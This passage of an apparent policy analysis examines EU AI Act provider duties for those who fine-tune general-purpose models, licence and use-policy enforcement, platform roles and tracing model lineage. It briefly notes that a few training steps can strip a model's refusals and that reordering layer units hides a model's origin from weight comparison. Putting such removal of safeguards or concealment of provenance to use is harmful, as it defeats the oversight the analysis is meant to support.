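The study measures only what a downstream developer could find out about a restriction, not whether it is legally enforceable. A restriction may still be binding after it has disappeared from the public record, or may be unenforceable even though it is visible.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The AI Act doesn't define when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

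A took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, so the threshold is 3 × 10^24. B's fine-tuning took about 2 × 10^20, or about 1/15,000 of the threshold.

If the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

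| | A's compute is known | A's compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the modifier | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| New training tokens needed to reach it | 10 trillion | About 110 billion |
| How far B falls below it | 15,000 times | About 170 times |

Suppose a company trains A on 200 billion tokens of legal documents, which takes 6 × 10^22 operations. If A's card gives the training compute, or the parameter and token counts needed to estimate it, the company is far below the threshold. If the card omits this information, the company becomes a provider. An omission by A's developer can therefore create legal duties for the company. The EU's Model Documentation Form doesn't prevent this, because developers report training compute only to authorities. A's developer should include the figure in the card, which takes only one line.

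The test has another weakness for models just below the systemic-risk threshold. If a company trained A on another 6.7 trillion tokens, it would add 2 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a third of A's compute, but it would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The guidelines' section on modifiers covers systemic-risk duties only where the original model was already classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission could still treat the company as a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and a significant change in systemic risk also counts, but the company would have to notice the problem itself.

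A model can also be modified several times without any one company meeting the test. For example, four companies in turn could each add 30% to the compute of the model they received, which is less than the required third.

The rule still appears to stand. An April 2026 version of the European Commission's *General FAQ* repeated the rule and added that it does not cover most fine-tuning. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports no change to it in the July amendments. (The law firm dates the guidelines to 2026, but the Commission's publication page gives 18 July 2025.) The Commission expects few modifiers to reach the threshold at present and may change its approach as they use more compute.

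### What the new provider must document

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only the modification. Its technical documentation covers the changes, and its copyright policy and public training summary cover the new data. If it releases the result under a qualifying free licence, the open-source exemption should remove the duty to produce technical documentation. If it is based outside the EU and the exemption does not apply, it must also appoint a representative in the EU.

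If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified version counts as one too, so its provider takes on all the systemic-risk duties, which are much heavier. The Commission's reason is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risk.

Below the threshold, the model rules don't require anyone to record B's new data, its lower refusal rates or its debt to X.

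Separate rules for AI systems cover some of these cases. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose change makes a system high-risk may become its provider. If a recruitment agency adapted B to rank job applicants, the agency would probably have to document the whole system, though these duties apply only from 2 December 2027. A's card advised against this use, but the agency may have seen only C's card.

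Companies that build on someone else's model usually rely on the documentation they receive and pass it on. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) argues that they are responsible for documenting only the layers they control, such as fine-tuning data and the documents a chatbot searches. This division is fair, but it assumes the upstream documentation exists. Contracts can fill gaps, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) outlines ways for providers and licensees to share the work. But a company that downloaded free weights usually has no negotiated contract.

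### Would a test based on risk work better?

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters for safety. A few dozen training steps can remove a model's refusals, which changes its behaviour far more than training on several billion extra tokens of legal text would.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a compute threshold with a structured check of whether a change creates or increases risks. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), they would count minor fine-tuning, new standing instructions and connecting a model to a document store as insubstantial changes. They would count major fine-tuning, training on human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking as substantial. They also argue that whoever makes a substantial change should count as the manufacturer under EU product liability law, and so may be liable for defects.

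Their test would in principle cover the person who removes A's refusals, but someone who does this anonymously won't file any documentation. The test is also less predictable than a calculation, because B's maker would have to assess its own risks before knowing whether the rules applied. Hacker and Holweg suggest simpler compliance options for small companies, which would help.

The proposed division of testing is useful whichever legal test applies. The base developer tests the original model with standard benchmarks, and the adapter tests its version in the setting where people will use it. If someone keeps a copy of the base model, investigators can later run the same request on both versions to see which developer introduced a fault. Open weights make this easy because anyone can keep a copy.

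### What a licence can carry downstream

A licence can set conditions on copying and changing a model, but permissive licences require very little documentation to be passed on. The MIT licence requires people to keep the copyright notice, and a developer who modifies a model could satisfy Apache 2.0's rule on changes with one sentence.

Acceptable use policies are even less likely to carry over when a model is passed on. Chae and colleagues explain that an open-source licence is a one-sided grant of permission, so it doesn't need the user's agreement. A use policy restricts the user, so the developer generally has to show that the user agreed to it or at least knew about it. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), for example, a federal appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms behind a link at the bottom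 of the page.

Apache 2.0 makes this harder because it gives everyone broad rights to use the model, and its full list of conditions for passing the model on includes no limits on use. A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 and bans some uses in a separate document, as Alibaba does with most Qwen models, is therefore trying to withdraw permission it gave in the license.

Developers can get clearer agreement by making people accept terms before downloading, which Hugging Face allows. But this covers only the person who accepts, so someone who downloads C from another page may never see A's terms.

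Custom licences such as Llama's avoid the contradiction by including the use policy, but courts haven't settled whether copyright covers model weights. Chae and colleagues think it is less likely to cover weights than software, because copyright requires a human author. If they are right, a licence that relies on copyright may be hard to enforce against someone who ignores it.

They propose a revised Apache licence for models, with these main changes:

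- a model card replaces the notice file, and anyone who modifies the model must state in an accompanying card that they did so;
- anyone who uses the model or its outputs to train another model, and distributes the result, must put the original's name at the start of the new name;
- the licence includes a use policy, taken from Llama 4, and the developer can end the licence after a serious breach;
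- the licence grants no rights over training data or prompts.

The naming rule would make some lineage visible even to people who never open the card. It would also cover X if X's provider used this licence, because the rule applies to outputs. But B's name would then have to begin with the names of both A and X, and C's with those of A, X, B and the other merged model. A field in the card would be a better way to record lineage.

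The revision also doesn't fix the main documentation problem. C's maker would have to say that it changed the model, but not what it changed or whether the old test results still held.

### The open-source objection

Many open-source developers would reject the use policy on principle. The Open Source Definition forbids licences that discriminate against fields of activity, so a licence that bans military or medical uses can't be open source. The rule also lets a developer combine components without checking whether each author approves of the product. Without it, C's maker would have to comply with the policies of every model in the merge, and those policies might differ.

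Critics also object that private companies write these policies alone and enforce them with little transparency. Criminals will ignore them, and a cautious hospital may avoid a useful model because it can't tell whether the policy allows its project.

Chae and colleagues reply that high-risk uses need limits and that a policy can shape expectations even when nobody sues. It can also give a hosting site grounds to remove a model. These are real benefits, but they don't require every model to carry a long list of banned uses. The EU exemption is another reason to keep policies narrow, because Llama 4's broad policy might go beyond the limited safety terms that the Commission allows.

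A better compromise would be a licence that leaves use unrestricted but requires anyone who publishes a derivative to name its parent models, describe the changes and mark the old test results as out of date. Apache 2.0 already requires a notice of changes, so this would extend an accepted condition. Some open-source developers might still find the licence too burdensome, and it would remain difficult to enforce.

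### Dividing the work

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, divided the open-model value chain into four roles in 2024: model providers, model adapters, hosting services and application developers. Casper and colleagues list use policies, documentation, incident reporting and monitoring among the measures in its report. For documentation, the four roles suggest a division like this:

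| Role | In the example | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | A's developer | Publish the full card, including compute; keep old versions online; announce faults |
| Adapter | Makers of B and C | Record parents, changes and new data; repeat the tests that the changes could affect |
| Host | Hugging Face | Show the parents' cards and restrictions; pass warnings to the makers of derivatives |
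| Application developer or deployer | A washing-machine company using B | Document its own instructions, filters and data; test the finished product; report faults upstream |

The host's role matters most for warnings. Tse and colleagues point out that a fix to an open-weight model reaches derivatives only if their developers choose to adopt it. Model A's developer doesn't know who those developers are, but Hugging Face can find every upload that names A as its parent.

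Hugging Face currently requires little documentation from people who upload modified models. It has removed malicious models after security companies reported them, but an uploader can leave the model card empty and the parent model field blank.

Xu and colleagues simulated three ways a platform could fill in missing licence information. In two, a model with no licence information inherited its status from its ancestors. In the third, every targeted model had to have a declared status, and the simulation counted a model as restricted if it had no ancestor to inherit from.

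| Share of missing cases the platform resolves | Horizon with inheritance only | Horizon with mandatory declaration (average) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 25% | 7 steps | 7.3 steps |
| 75% | Anywhere from 7 to over 30 steps | 19.8 steps |

Inheritance does little at first because many models belong to families in which no ancestor ever stated its terms. Mandatory declaration avoids this problem, but part of its advantage comes from marking unlabelled models "restricted" by default. The simulation then counts their status as settled, even if their developers never intended any restriction. The results therefore measure how many models would have a status, whether or not it is correct.

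A platform could start more simply by refusing to publish a model until the uploader names its parents or selects "trained from scratch" or "unknown". Some people would give false answers or move to another site, but most missing entries probably come from haste, and a required field would fix those with little effort. Chae and colleagues also suggest rewarding well-documented models with badges and better visibility, and delisting models that people repeatedly misuse.

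### Working out a model's parents afterwards

When an uploader doesn't list a model's parents, other people can sometimes infer them. Xu and colleagues did this across all of Hugging Face, using text and file names. Their method agreed well with GPT-5's judgements on a sample of 417 models, but it works only if the uploader left some clue. It couldn't identify C's parents if C's maker chose a new name and wrote nothing.

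Comparing the weights can work without any text. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so B's weights would still closely resemble A's, and a compressed copy would keep most of the pattern. This kind of comparison fails in several ways:

- It may show that two models are related without showing which came first, or whether both descend from a third.
- Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder the units inside each layer. The model behaves exactly as before, but a simple comparison of the weights no longer finds a match.
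- Distillation copies no weights, so the comparison can't detect X's influence on B.

Testers could instead look for signs of X in B's answers, such as phrases repeated from X or a tendency to introduce itself as X. This evidence is weak because text from popular chatbots is all over the web, and B might have learned these patterns there.

Xu and colleagues recommend recording which model a derivative came from at the time it is made, through signed licence records, signatures embedded in the weights or a registry run by the platform. They acknowledge that these methods are immature. A registry entry could prove that one model descends from another, but the derivative's maker would still have to run the refusal tests.
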